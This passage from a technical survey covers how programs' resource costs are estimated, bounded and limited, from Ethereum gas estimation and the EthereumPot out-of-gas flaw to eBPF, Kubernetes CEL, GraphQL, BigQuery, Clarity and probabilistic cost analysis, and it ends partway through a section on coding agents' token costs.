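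Some operations also require more gas to be available than they use. The EVM allows a storage write only if more than 2,300 gas is left. If a repeated write and everything after it use 200 gas, the limit must still leave 2,301 at that point, and the unused 2,101 is returned. Contracts can set similar minimums. In one of Cabral and colleagues' examples, a function cancels the run if less than 30,000 gas remains, although the rest of the function uses only 31.

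A transaction's receipt records the gas it used, which can be less than the limit it needed, so a sender who copies that figure can set a limit that is too low. In a sample of calls that read the remaining gas or facts about the current block, such as its time or number, the minimum gas limit differed from gas used by a median of 6.08% and a mean of 297.27%. The mean is much larger because a few contracts require very large gas reserves.

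### How long an estimate stays good

An estimate depends on the stored data at the time of the trial, and other transactions can change that data before the real transaction runs. Cabral and colleagues measured how such changes affect estimates, using blocks from September 2022. They took the first transaction of each block if it was a successful contract call, which gave them 38,174 calls. For each call they ran `eth_estimateGas` on the stored data from 1, 6, 11, 21 and 101 blocks earlier, and treated the estimate from one block earlier as the true value.

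They separated the calls that read the remaining gas or facts about the current block from those that don't. The errors were as follows:

| Age of the estimate | Calls that read neither: median error | Mean error | Calls that read either: median error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 blocks (about 2 minutes) | 0% | 0.81% | 0% | 7.65% |
| 21 blocks (about 4 minutes) | 0% | 1.07% | 0.01% | 8.5% |
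| 101 blocks (about 20 minutes) | 0% | 2.04% | 0.55% | 9.3% |

Cabral and colleagues conclude that an estimate is nearly perfect for up to 11 blocks, but their statistical test supports this only for the 4,875 of 38,174 calls that read neither the remaining gas nor block data. For the other calls, the loss of precision was already statistically significant after 6 blocks, although at least half of the estimates were still exact after 11.

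The errors also leave out some calls, because the comparison included a call only if every method under test returned an answer for it. Among the calls that read block facts or the remaining gas, 22,970 qualified with estimates one block old and 16,092 with estimates eleven blocks old. Many of the missing calls probably failed when the client ran them on older data, which would have left the sender with no estimate. The percentages also treat an estimate 1% too high and one 1% too low as equally wrong, although the sender pays almost nothing extra for the high one and loses the fee with the low one.

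Even so, Cabral and colleagues found that running the transaction was far better than averaging the gas used by the last ten calls to the same function. For calls that read block data or the remaining gas, the averaging method had a median error of 19.23% at 11 blocks.

Senders can protect themselves by adding a margin, such as setting a gas limit of 120,000 when the estimate is 100,000. Ethereum refunds unused gas, so the margin usually costs nothing. Cabral and colleagues warn against very large margins. A faulty contract could burn all of the extra gas, and whoever assembles the block earns more when transactions use more gas, so they have a reason to place a transaction where it will use more.

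### What a trial run misses

A trial run can give a wrong gas estimate when the contract's behaviour depends on what happens between the trial and the real call. If the call loops through a list and more people join the list after the trial, the loop makes more passes. The call can also take a different branch because a deadline has passed.

A hostile contract can check for signs of a trial run. Clients may fill in placeholder values for facts that don't exist yet, such as who will assemble the block, and the contract can use little gas and do no harm when it finds them. The gas limit still caps the fee in the real run, but it doesn't protect the other assets the contract can reach.

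Despite these gaps, trial runs have become the usual way to set a limit because they suit Ethereum's design. A sender needs a figure for one transaction with known inputs, not a formula for all inputs. The contract's code and data are in the shared record, so the client can run exactly what the network will run. The price list makes the result the same on every machine. If the estimate is too low, the cap stops the run and the sender loses only the fee.

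A contract's author has a different problem, because the contract may stay in use for years while its lists grow, and a trial run on today's data doesn't account for that growth.

### Formulas from the contract's code

The compiler for Solidity, the most common language for contracts, can estimate each function's gas use, but only as a constant or infinity. It gives infinity for a function that loops over a list. *Running on Fumes* (Albert, Gordillo and colleagues, 2018) presents GASTAP, which derives a formula in such cases. GASTAP uses the cost equations described earlier and solves them with PUBS.

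GASTAP analyses the compiled EVM instructions because some of the work doesn't appear in the source code. For example, a function in the lottery contract returns the list of players and contains no loop, but the compiler adds one to copy the list. Most instructions have a fixed price. Where an instruction has two possible prices, GASTAP uses the higher one. In 2018, writing to storage cost 20,000 gas if it filled an empty slot and 5,000 otherwise, so GASTAP counted 20,000 for every write. Where the price depends on a value, such as the length of a text, GASTAP includes it in the formula as a function of that value.

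Temporary memory needs a separate analysis. Using the first *a* places in memory costs 3*a* + *a*²/512 gas in total, rounded down, however often the program uses them. A thousand places cost 4,953 gas and ten thousand cost 225,312. GASTAP therefore looks for the highest place that any instruction uses. If GASTAP can't determine where a program writes, it has to discard what it had inferred about the contents of memory, because the write could have changed any of them.

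Albert and colleagues applied GASTAP to 258,541 public functions from real contracts. Leaving memory aside, the results were:

| Result | Functions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bound | 223,294 | 86.37% |
| Formula | 14,167 | 5.48% |
| No answer within one minute | 13,140 | 5.08% |
| Gas use is finite, but no formula | 7,095 | 2.74% |
| No proof that every loop ends | 716 | 0.28% |
| Control flow too complex | 129 | 0.05% |

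The bounds for memory had a similar success rate. The whole analysis took about 343 hours, or less than five seconds per function.

The share of functions with a bound, 91.85%, makes the method look more powerful than it is. Most of these functions have a constant bound, and the Solidity compiler gave the same totals for the constant-bound functions in the lottery contract. GASTAP adds the most for the 14,167 functions with a formula. Albert and colleagues also had to exclude 19% of the contract files because the tools that reconstruct a program from its instructions failed on them. They did not compare the formulas with the gas that real transactions used.

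Cabral and colleagues review later tools, most of which estimate gas instead of proving a bound. GASOL is a later version of GASTAP that also helps to optimize contracts. V-GAS fills a contract's storage with random values, sends it many trial transactions, and uses a genetic algorithm to search for the most expensive ones. TDGE trains machine learning models on such runs. V-GAS and TDGE can handle functions whose gas use depends on stored data, but their trial runs may miss the most expensive case. Cabral and colleagues could test few alternatives to `eth_estimateGas` because the source code for most of the tools wasn't available.

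### A lottery with room for fifteen players

The formula for a lottery contract named EthereumPot reveals a flaw that its authors could easily have missed. The contract adds each player's address to one list and their tickets to another. When a game ends, it asks an outside service, Oraclize, for a random number. Oraclize replies by calling the contract's callback function, always with a limit of 400,000 gas. In outline, the callback does this:

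```python
def callback(random_number):
    winner = find_winner(random_number)     # goes through the ticket list
    if send(winner, 0.98 * balance):
        if send(owner, balance):            # whatever is left
            start_new_game()
```

GASTAP gives a bound of 229,380 gas plus 5,836 for each entry in the ticket list and 5,057 for each entry in the address list. Smaller terms depend on the lengths of two texts that Oraclize sends. Both lists have one entry per player, so each player adds 10,893 gas. Searching for the winner accounts for 779 of this. The rest, 5,057 for each list, probably comes from emptying both lists for the next game, since overwriting a stored value cost 5,000 gas in 2018.

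| Players | Bound without texts and memory | Left from 400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 338,310 | 61,690 |
| 15 | 392,775 | 7,225 |
| 16 | 403,668 | None (3,668 too few) |

If the callback runs out of gas, the EVM undoes all its changes. Nobody wins, no new game starts, and the money stays in the contract. The refunds for emptying the lists don't help, because they arrive only after a successful run. Albert and colleagues conclude that the contract should admit at most 15 players or use a higher gas limit for larger games.

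A game with 16 players won't necessarily fail. If the first player wins, the search ends after one pass and saves up to 15 × 779 = 11,685 gas, which is more than the shortfall. The bound doesn't quite guarantee that a game with 15 players will succeed, because the remaining 7,225 gas must also cover the text terms and memory. GASTAP showed that the callback's memory use is finite but found no bound on it.

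A flaw like this is an out-of-gas vulnerability, which lets a contract's gas use grow beyond the limit it runs with, and other people can exploit it. The minimum bet in EthereumPot was 0.01 ether, so someone could put a payout at risk with sixteen bets, or 0.16 ether plus fees. Neither testing with five players nor running `eth_estimateGas` on the day the contract opened would reveal the problem. MadMax, by Neville Grech and colleagues, searches compiled contracts for known patterns of this flaw but doesn't calculate how large a list can safely become.

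Raising the gas limit helps only up to the 16,777,216 gas that a transaction may now carry. If Oraclize could supply that much, the same formula would give a maximum of (16,777,216 − 229,380) / 10,893, or 1,519 players. A larger game would need a contract that spreads the work over several transactions.

GASTAP found no bound for the function that sells tickets. Its loop subtracts the minimum bet from the payment until too little is left, counting one ticket per pass. The contract sets the minimum bet in code that runs only when the contract is created and isn't part of the stored program. GASTAP therefore had to allow for a minimum bet of zero, which would make the loop run forever. When Albert and colleagues supplied the missing fact about the minimum bet, GASTAP found a bound.

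### When the prices change

All the figures for EthereumPot use 2018 gas prices, and an old bound can become unsound when prices rise. GASTAP's bound for the search alone is 1,555 gas plus 779 per player, or 13,240 for 15 players. Since an upgrade in 2021, the first read of a stored value in a transaction costs 2,100 gas, so reading 15 entries of the ticket list now takes at least 31,500 gas for the reads alone. The gas used by the search still grows in proportion to the number of players, but the bound's coefficients are wrong. As with amortized analysis, correcting them requires rerunning the analysis with the new prices.

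Ethereum's developers change an operation's price when it no longer reflects the work involved. Nixo and Havel describe an operation for arithmetic on very large numbers that was so underpriced that one transaction could take up most of the time available for processing a block. The December 2025 upgrade raised the operation's minimum price from 200 to 500 gas and removed a one-third discount.

A larger change is under way for stored data. *EIP-8007* (Silva and Dietrichs, 2025) lists the proposals for the next upgrade, Glamsterdam, which aim to bring gas prices into line with each other. One of the main proposals, EIP-8037, raises the price of creating new data. Client code on docs.rs, a software documentation site, charges 1,530 gas per byte for 64 bytes per new stored value, or 97,920 gas, compared with 20,000 in GASTAP's cost model. Another, *EIP-8038* (Silva, Ng and Dietrichs, 2025),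 raises the price of reaching existing data, because the stored data has grown and finding something in it takes longer.

At 97,920 gas per new value, a transaction at the cap of 16,777,216 gas could create only 171 new values. *Glamsterdam*, the upgrade's official description, explains that gas for new data will come from a separate reservoir, so that these charges don't count toward the computation limit. A contract that checks its remaining gas will get only the amount left for computation. Some prices will also fall, and a simple payment between existing accounts could become up to 71% cheaper.

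Raising the gas charge for an operation can break contracts that rely on fixed gas amounts. When a Solidity contract pays someone with `send`, as EthereumPot does, the recipient's code gets 2,300 gas to run. If the recipient is a contract that reads one stored value, the read uses 2,100 gas and stays within that limit. The Ethereum Foundation's *Test SLOAD Gas*, which documents tests for the new rules, lists the read at 3,000 gas, so the payment would fail. In EthereumPot, a failed payment to the winner also prevents a new game from starting.

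Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) reran past transactions under the new prices to find out how many contracts have such problems. The large majority gave exactly the same result. Others still succeeded but used a different amount of gas, or succeeded once the gas limit was raised. A small group failed even with a much higher limit, typically because of a fixed gas amount in a contract or a transaction signed in advance. The paper also warns wallet developers that stored gas figures will be too low after the upgrade and will cause transactions to fail.

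The repairs have delayed the upgrade. According to Coin Insider's *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Faces 2027 Delay Over Smart Contract Compatibility*, developers at a meeting on 19 November 2026 considered mid-January 2027 the earliest realistic date, and the foundation had contacted more than 50 affected companies. The developers had not approved a date, and some wanted to look at changing the new rules instead, which could postpone the upgrade to April or May.

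Replaying old transactions, like profiling, covers only inputs that have already been run, so a contract whose list has never grown long enough to cause trouble would pass. The foundation therefore advises developers to review any code with fixed gas amounts, even if its search tool doesn't list their contract. Static analysis could help, because a formula with the new prices covers list sizes that no past transaction has reached. The developer of a lottery like EthereumPot could use such a formula to find the new maximum number of players before the upgrade takes effect.

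## Which systems already refuse code whose cost they cannot bound?

Some systems check code before accepting it and refuse it if they can't establish a limit on the resources it will use. Most of them run outsiders' code on shared machines, where one demanding program can slow down everyone else's. Ethereum instead runs any contract and relies on the gas limit to stop it if it uses too much.

### eBPF programs in the Linux kernel

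The extended Berkeley Packet Filter (eBPF) lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of an operating system, for example to filter network traffic. A program that never ended could freeze the machine. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) explains that a verifier therefore checks every program before it runs.

The verifier steps through the instructions on each path and tracks the possible values of every variable. Until 2019 it rejected any program with a loop, so programmers had the compiler write out the loop's body once per pass. According to eBPF Docs, the verifier has accepted loops since Linux 5.3 if it can follow them to the end. A loop with 100 passes of 20 instructions adds at least 2,000 instructions to the verifier's work, and more if it contains branches.

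The programmer has to write loops that the verifier can follow to the end. Suppose a loop has the test `i < len`, where `len` comes from a network packet and could be in the billions. The verifier follows one pass after another and stops without reaching the end. With the test `i < len && i < 100`, it finishes after 100 passes.

The Linux kernel won't load a BPF program if its verifier has to check more than one million instructions. The kernel's documentation also lists other limits, including one on nested calls and a maximum length of 4,096 instructions for programs from users without special privileges. Alden (2025) explains in *Taking BPF programs beyond one-million instructions* that the verifier can't solve the halting problem, so it has to treat a program as too long unless it can prove otherwise.

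The one-million limit applies to the verifier's work, which can be far larger than the program's own. Suppose a program executes about 100 instructions per run and has 20 `if` statements in a row, giving 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible paths. The verifier abandons a path when it reaches a state it has already checked, which usually keeps its work much lower. If it can't match any states, it exceeds the limit and rejects the program. Starovoitov wrote in *bpf*, the patch that set the limit, that whether a program loads now depends only on the "smartness" of the verifier.

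Programmers have complained about such rejections. LWN, a news site about Linux, reports that the verifier can't prove that some correct and safe programs end, because it would have to work through too many states and passes. *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023) reports that developers of Cilium, a networking project, regularly adjust their code to satisfy the verifier. Most programs never come near the limit, and Alden reports that Starovoitov argued in a talk that correctly written ones shouldn't reach it.

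Newer kernels also offer helpers that repeat code without making the verifier follow every pass. The `bpf_loop` helper, for example, runs a function up to 8,388,608 times. This saves verification work but weakens the limit on running time. Two nested loops of that size allow about 70 trillion passes, so a program proven to end could still run for more than 19 hours at a billion passes a second.

### Validation rules in Kubernetes

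Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, lets users define their own types of object and attach rules that every such object must satisfy. The rules are written in the Common Expression Language (CEL), in which a program is a single expression that produces a value. When a user submits a rule, the server estimates its worst-case cost and rejects it if the estimate is too high (Kubernetes, 2022).

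Suppose an object contains a list of members, and no two members may have the same name:

```
self.members.all(x, self.members.exists_one(y, y.name == x.name))
```

For each member, the rule goes through the whole list and checks that exactly one entry has that name. If the list has n members, this takes n² comparisons. Suppose a comparison costs one unit, the limit is 10 million units, and the largest object that the server accepts has room for a million members:

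| Declared maximum | Estimated cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 members | 10,000 | Accepted |
| 3,000 members | 9 million | Accepted |
| 4,000 members | 16 million | Rejected |
| None | 1 trillion | Rejected |

The server rejects the last version even if every real list has five members. A rule that went through the list only once would cost a million units and pass without a declaration. This fits the project's statement that a rule typically exceeds the limit only if its cost grows at least quadratically with something that has no declared size.

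The fix is to add one line, `maxItems: 100`, to the object's description. Strings can have a declared maximum length too, which matters here because long names take longer to compare. Unlike an annotation in an analyser, which may be wrong, the declaration also restricts the data. The server refuses an object with 101 members, so no real list can be longer than the one in the estimate.

The server still counts the actual cost each time it evaluates a rule, and stops if the count passes a second limit. Google (2023) notes that rules rarely reach this limit, because the server has already rejected those with the highest estimated costs. A rule can still reach it, for instance when an object consists almost entirely of one very long list.

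### GraphQL queries

GraphQL is a language for requesting data from a web service. A query can ask for lists inside lists, so a few lines can request an enormous amount of data. *A Principled Approach to GraphQL Query Cost Analysis* (Cha, Davis and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier survey in which more than 80% of commercial or large open-source services allowed queries whose worst case grows exponentially with their length. In the paper's own check of 30 public services, 25 described no way of analysing a query's cost.

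Their method derives a bound from the query's text. This query asks for 100 issues and up to 20 comments on each:

```graphql
{
  repository(name: "node") {
    issues(first: 100) {
      comments(first: 20) { text }
    }
  }
}
```

The response contains at most 1 repository, 100 issues and 100 × 20 comments, or 2,101 objects. The service makes up to 102 function calls to fetch them, one for the repository, one for the list of issues, and one for each issue's comments. Cha and colleagues compute both numbers because the client's load depends mainly on the size of the response, and the provider's on the work of producing it. Another level of 100 items per comment would add up to 200,000 objects.

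The provider has to declare which arguments limit a list, how long a list can be when the query sets no limit, and the weight of each kind of data. For GitHub, these declarations took 50 lines, compared with 22,071 lines for the description of its data. The median analysis took 3 milliseconds.

Cha and colleagues proved that the bound holds if the service respects the limits, and tested it on 5,000 random queries each to GitHub and Yelp. None of the bounds was too low, but some were much looser than others:

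| Bound | GitHub, function calls | GitHub, objects | Yelp, function calls | Yelp, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 54.7% | 8.4% | 60.1% | 21.8% |
| Less than 25% too high | 84.9% | 60.3% | 63.0% | 26.1% |
| Less than 50% too high | 92.2% | 84.0% | 66.7% | 30.1% |

The new bounds overestimated the number of objects in GitHub's responses by a median of 19%, compared with 634% for an open-source library that couldn't read the limits in the query. Two other libraries underestimated the size for about 64% of the queries, so they can't serve as a safeguard. The new bounds were looser for large queries, because a service often has too little data to fill every list. To avoid burdening the services, Cha and colleagues sent no queries with an estimate above 1,000, so the test leaves out the queries that a provider would most want to refuse.

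The proof's assumption failed once, when two of Yelp's functions ignored the limit in the query. Yelp confirmed that this was a bug. The ticket script depends on the same assumption about `fetch_tickets`.

When Cha and colleagues studied GitHub, it rejected overly complex queries before running them, but its analysis mishandled some lists. They sent it a query whose cost was exponential, and GitHub accepted the query and ran it until it timed out. GitHub has since fixed the error. Yelp rejected queries with more than four levels of nesting and deducted the actual cost of other queries from the client's allowance after running them. A client that had almost used up its allowance could therefore exceed it with one large query.

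Even sound bounds may be too loose for some providers. *Learning GraphQL Query Costs* (Mavroudeas, Baudart and colleagues, 2021) reports that worst-case analysis tends to grossly overestimate cost. It presents a machine learning model that estimates cost far more accurately but does not bound it.

### A limit in bytes that is also a limit in dollars

BigQuery, Google's database service, charges on-demand customers for the bytes a query reads. Google Cloud's *Estimate and control costs* describes a dry run, which checks a query without running it and reports how many bytes it would read. Customers can also set a maximum number of bytes billed, and a query whose estimate is above that maximum fails without charge.

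At an assumed price of $6 per tebibyte (2⁴⁰ bytes), a customer who wants to spend at most $3 on a query sets the maximum to half a tebibyte, or 549,755,813,888 bytes. The customer doesn't have to describe the data, because the service already has the tables. The error message for a rejected query also gives the maximum it would need. In Google Cloud's example, the customer allowed 1,000,000 bytes and the query needed 10,485,760.

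This check is simple because the price doesn't depend on computation. A query that sorts a table and compares its rows in complicated ways costs the same as one that adds up the same columns. Adding `LIMIT 10` usually doesn't lower the price either, since the service still reads the whole table. Customers who pay for processing capacity instead can't calculate their costs from the bytes read, and control them by limiting how much capacity they reserve.

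In a clustered table, BigQuery stores related rows together and can skip blocks that a query doesn't need, so the estimate is an upper bound. With a maximum of 0.5 tebibytes, a query estimated at 0.8 fails even if it would have read only 0.1.

The maximum applies to each query separately, so an agent script that sends 50 queries, each just below $3, could still spend nearly $150. Daily quotas limit the total, and Google Cloud blocks further queries once a user or project reaches its quota.

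### Contract languages designed for bounds

Clarity is the contract language of Stacks, a blockchain linked to Bitcoin. Stacks' *Understanding Clarity's Decidability* explains that functions can't call themselves and that loops can only go through lists, whose maximum length the programmer must declare. Maps, which are tables of keys and values, need no declared size, but a contract can't go through all their entries.

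The lottery described earlier shows what programmers give up. In Clarity, the author would have to declare the maximum number of players when writing the contract, and an analyser would use that number in its bound. A contract with no limit on players can't pay everybody in one call. Stacks recommends that users do such operations themselves, for example by collecting their own refunds, which means each user has to send a transaction.

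*Clarity Execution Cost Assessment* (Blankstein and Rosenbluth, 2019) measures a contract's cost by its running time, the number of reads, the number of writes, and the amounts of data read and written. Its static analysis assumes every list is at its declared maximum and, where the code branches, takes the higher value for each measure separately. If one branch makes one write and takes 1 unit of time, and the other makes no writes and takes 2 units, the analysis counts one write and 2 units of time, although no run uses both.

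A dynamic rule counts only what a run actually does. A loop over a list that has room for 1,000 entries but holds three counts as 1,000 passes under the static rule and three under the dynamic one. According to *More Accurate Cost Functions for Clarity Native Functions*, a 2021 proposal, the network tracks costs dynamically. Each block may use at most 5 billion units of running time. A block that exceeds this or any of the four other limits is invalid, and whoever produced it loses the reward. In an example from Hiro's developer guide *Validating your contracts*, a call to a simple counter uses 4,775 units.

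Stacks claims that a Clarity call can't run out of gas partway, because an analyser can work out the cost beforehand. The language makes this analysis possible, but someone still has to run it and compare the result with the limit. The tools for it are recent. In March 2026, *Fix* (brady-stacks, 2026) proposed a correction to a static cost analyser for Clarity, which gave an inaccurate maximum cost when a function passed a list of one number to another function that accepts up to 64.

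The bound also depends on how many units the system charges for each operation. Stacks launched with charges that its developers deliberately set too high, and the 2021 proposal lowered most of them based on measured running times. The charge for adding two numbers would fall from 3,000 units to 174. But the charge for checking a digital signature would rise from 1,000 to 13,488, so under the original charge, a static bound for a contract that checks many signatures would have been far below its real running time.

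Simplicity, which Russell O'Connor introduced in 2017 for Bitcoin-like blockchains, is stricter. It has no loops or recursion, and all its data types are finite. To repeat a step 64 times, a programmer writes a program that does it twice, then another that runs the first one twice, and so on for six doublings in total. The network's software derives a bound on the program's cost before running it, and rejects the transaction if the bound exceeds the limit set by the transaction's size. This model suits fixed conditions on a payment, such as requiring two signatures out of three, but not programs whose input can have any length.

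### Four things that Python lacks

All these systems combine some restriction on the code with a source of sizes, a price for each operation, and a limit that applies while the code runs:

| System | Restriction | Where the sizes come from | What has a price | Limit during or after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eBPF | Only loops that the verifier can handle | Limits in the program's text | Instructions examined | 33 jumps from one program to another |
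| CEL in Kubernetes | One expression per rule | The object's description | Units of estimated cost | Actual cost of each evaluation |
| GraphQL | Queries have no loops | The query and the provider's settings | Function calls or objects | Time limit at GitHub, allowance at Yelp |
| BigQuery, on demand | Price ignores computation | The stored tables | Bytes read | Daily quotas |
| Clarity | No recursion or open-ended loops | Declared list lengths | Five measures of cost | Charges during the run, limits per block |

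GitHub's faulty analysis shows why a provider would keep the limit in the last column, even though outsiders might expect these systems not to need one. eBPF has the weakest limit, which counts only jumps between programs. Programmers use these jumps to split a large program into parts that the verifier checks separately.

An ordinary Python script has none of the four. Its loops can run forever, its functions can call themselves, and it can build new code from text and run it. A type such as `list[str]` sets no maximum length, and Python doesn't enforce the type anyway. The line `ask_model(prompt)` contains no price. Python stops recursion at about 1,000 nested calls by default, but it doesn't track paid calls or the money spent.

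The software that carries out a script's paid calls can supply prices and a meter without changes to the script. Loop restrictions and maximum sizes have to be in the code itself, so whoever wants them must control how the agent writes it.

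## How well can cost be forecast when no bound can be proved?

A script whose paid calls depend on chance may have no bound at all and still have a predictable cost. Take a loop that sends an item to an unreliable paid service until one call succeeds:

```python
while not submit(item):   # 1 paid call per try
    pass
```

Assume each try succeeds with probability 0.8, whatever happened before, and the owner pays for every try. The loop has no worst case, because any number of failures in a row is possible. But the average number of tries is 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the chance of needing more than five is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000.

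If the script has 200 items to send, it needs 250 tries on average, and the chance that it needs more than 300 is below one in a million. The chance that at least one of the 200 loops needs more than five tries is 1 − (1 − 0.00032)²⁰⁰, or about 6%. If each loop gave up after five tries, about one batch in 16 would leave at least one item unsent.

### When failures come together

These figures are for independent failures, but real services often fail for minutes at a time. If the script tries once a second and the service is down for ten minutes, one loop makes 600 tries. If failures were independent, the probability of that would be 0.2⁶⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴¹⁹, so seeing it happen would show that they aren't. A script that handles 20 items in parallel would make 12,000 tries during the outage. At 1 cent each, they would cost $120, compared with an expected $2.50 for the whole batch.

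Rare outages also raise the average number of tries. If 1% of loops run into a ten-minute outage, the average rises from 1.25 to about 7.2. If the service has even a 1 in 1,000 chance of never answering again, for example because the provider has closed the account, the average is infinite. A tester who measured the success rate on a quiet day would miss both effects.

### Proving an average

*Bounded Expectations* (Ngo, Carbonneaux and Hoffmann, 2018) extends automatic amortized resource analysis to programs that make random choices. In the original method, the credit before a step must cover the step's cost plus the credit needed afterwards. With random choices, it only has to cover the step's cost plus the average credit needed afterwards.

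For the retry loop, let q be the credit before each try. Each try uses 1 unit. With probability 0.8 the loop then ends and needs no more credit, and with probability 0.2 it needs q again. So q must satisfy q ≥ 1 + 0.2q. The smallest solution is q = 1.25, which is the exact average number of units the loop uses.

The same reasoning works for a script that adds tasks to its own queue. Suppose each task costs 1 unit and adds two follow-up tasks with probability 0.25. If every waiting task carries k units, those units must cover the task itself and, on average, k units for each follow-up, so k ≥ 1 + 0.25 × 2k. The smallest solution is k = 2, so a queue of ten tasks costs 20 units on average. If the probability of follow-ups rises to 0.5, the condition becomes k ≥ 1 + k, which has no solution. The queue still empties with probability 1, but the average cost is infinite.

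*Bounded Expectations* presents a fully automatic analysis whose bounds can contain products and powers of several inputs. In many cases it needs only a standard linear programming solver, and a user can extend the bounds by hand where the automation fails. Ngo and colleagues proved the method sound and tested it on 39 probabilistic programs and randomised algorithms. The constant factors in the bounds were very precise, and for many programs they were the best possible. *Raising Expectations* (2020) automates expected-cost analysis with types, and notes that researchers have adapted very few of the many cost analyses to programs with random choices.

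The guarantee covers the average over all runs, and it holds only if the probabilities in the program are correct. The solver does not check the 0.8 success probability, just as it does not check the prices it is given. If the service succeeds only half the time, the average is 2 tries, which exceeds the proved bound of 1.25.

### Why an average is not a cap

Two scripts can each cost $2 on average but carry different risks. One costs exactly $2 every time. The other costs $1 in 999 runs out of 1,000 and $1,001 in the remaining one. A bound on average cost can't distinguish them, but an owner with $50 can safely run only the first.

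A tail bound gives more information by limiting the probability that the cost reaches a chosen threshold. Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Bounds on Resource Usage of Probabilistic Programs*, study how to derive both average-cost bounds and tail bounds from a program. Markov's inequality gives a tail bound from the average alone. For the retry loop, which averages 1.25 tries, it shows only that at most 1.25/6, or 21%, of runs need six tries or more.

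Applying Markov's inequality to a score that grows much faster than the number of tries gives a better bound. The score starts at 1 and quadruples with each try. Its average final value W satisfies W = 4 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × W), so W = 16. A run with six or more tries ends with a score of at least 4⁶ = 4,096, so at most 16/4,096, or 0.4%, of runs take that many. The true figure is 0.032%, so the bound is about 12 times too high, but it is far better than 21%.

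Tail bounds suit an owner who can accept a small known risk. They don't limit how much a run can cost when it exceeds the bound. They also depend on the same assumed probabilities as the average, so an outage that makes 20 loops fail together invalidates both.

### Fitting a formula to measured runs

Another method is to run the program on many inputs and fit a formula to the measured costs. This always gives an answer, even for programs that static analysis can't bound, but the formula can easily be too low. *Robust Resource Bounds with Static Analysis and Bayesian Inference* (Pham, Saad and Hoffmann, 2024) combines the two approaches in a type system called Hybrid AARA. It uses both the credit-based analysis of types and Bayesian inference, a statistical method that starts from a range of plausible answers and weights them by how well they fit the data. Hybrid AARA produces a probability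 distribution over likely bounds instead of a single formula.

Pham and colleagues proved that Hybrid AARA is "statistically sound" under standard assumptions about the measured resource use. This guarantee is weaker than the soundness of a type-based bound because it concerns how the inference treats the data. In their experiments, Hybrid AARA handled programs that purely static analysis could not, and was more accurate and robust than data fitting alone.

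A later variant, resource decomposition, uses different methods for different parts of the problem. Suppose a sorting program makes at most n comparisons at each level of its recursion. A static analyser can prove a bound of n × d comparisons, where d is the recursion depth, but may be unable to prove that d grows only logarithmically. Measured runs can supply the missing formula for d. With 1,000 items and a depth of 10, the combined bound is 10,000 comparisons, while a method that had to allow for a depth of 1,000 would give a bound of one million.

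The combined bound is sound if the formula for d is sound, but if that formula came from measurements and is too low for some input, the combined bound may also be too low. *Implementing Hybrid Resource Analysis in Resource Aware ML 2* (2026), a student project, largely automates this combination in RaML 2, a tool for Standard ML programs. Frontull and colleagues report that resource decomposition found the correct growth rate for one merge sort program, but only 59.5% of the bounds it sampled were sound.

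### What "empirically sound" covers

Compas, the path-exploring tool from the first section, uses a constraint solver instead of sampling. The solver discards combinations of branches that no input can produce, and for each input size Compas keeps the highest cost of any remaining path.

It then fits a formula built from terms such as M, M² and M log M, with no negative coefficients. The gap between the formula and the recorded costs below it must not shrink as the inputs grow, unless the formula meets the cost exactly. This rule is meant to keep a formula that starts too high from falling below the true cost just beyond the explored range. A solver for mixed-integer linear programs, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, finds the coefficients.

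Frontull and colleagues proved that such a formula is empirically sound in the sense defined in the first section. If the explored inputs are lists of up to four integers, the guarantee covers every value those integers can take. It doesn't extend to lists of five, where the rule about gaps is only a precaution.

One of the 46 benchmarks shows how a formula can fail beyond the explored inputs. The program, Duplicates, removes repeated entries from a list of lists by comparing the entries in pairs. Compas fitted the formula M + 12M₁, where M is the number of entries and M₁ is the length of the longest one. For 20 entries of 10 elements each, the formula predicts 140 ticks. But 20 entries form 190 pairs, and comparing each pair can take 10 ticks, for a total of 1,900. Compas chose the wrong kind of formula because the effect of multiplying the two sizes was not clear enough in the small inputs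 it explored.

Extrapolation can also overestimate cost. For a merge sort program whose cost is proportional to M log M, Compas chose a quadratic formula because it fitted the small inputs better. Frontull and colleagues checked results beyond the explored range using RaML's bounds, plots, or reasoning about each program. For one bubble sort program that RaML couldn't bound, they confirmed by hand that Compas's formula, 1 + M², holds for all list lengths.

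Compas would be hard to apply to an agent script because it needs to follow every branch through the code. When a script branches on a model's answer, the code does not contain the rule that produces the answer. Compas could treat the answer as an arbitrary value, but it would then have to count answers the model would almost never give.

### How much coding agents vary

A language model can read a script and forecast its cost without any formal method. The owner needs a figure in tokens or dollars, so a growth rate alone isn't enough. Forecasting is harder for coding agents, because they decide what to do as they go.

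*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* measures how much the cost of the same task varies between runs. The researchers ran eight models four times each on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Total tokens on the same task differed by as much as a factor of 30. The most expensive task used about 7 million more tokens on average than the cheapest task.

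Input tokens, the text that the model reads, accounted for most of the cost because the agent sends the whole conversation again on every turn. Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and cached, but the volume outweighs the discount. At the GPT-5 prices listed in the study, a million tokens cost $1.25 as new input, $0.125 as cached input and $10 as output. A run with 2 million cached tokens, 100,000 new input tokens and 15,000 output tokens would cost 25 cents for cached input, 12.5 cents for new input and 15 cents for output. In the researchers' detailed analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached input was the largest cost in every phase of the work.

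Across runs of the same task, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, agents more often viewed or edited the same files again. Models also differed in how many extra tokens they used on tasks they couldn't solve. On the 100 tasks that every model failed, GPT-5 used fewer than 500,000 more tokens than on the 230 tasks that every model solved, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more.

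SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long a developer would need for each task, but these only weakly predicted token use. Of the tasks that experts expected to take less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

### Asking the agent for a quote

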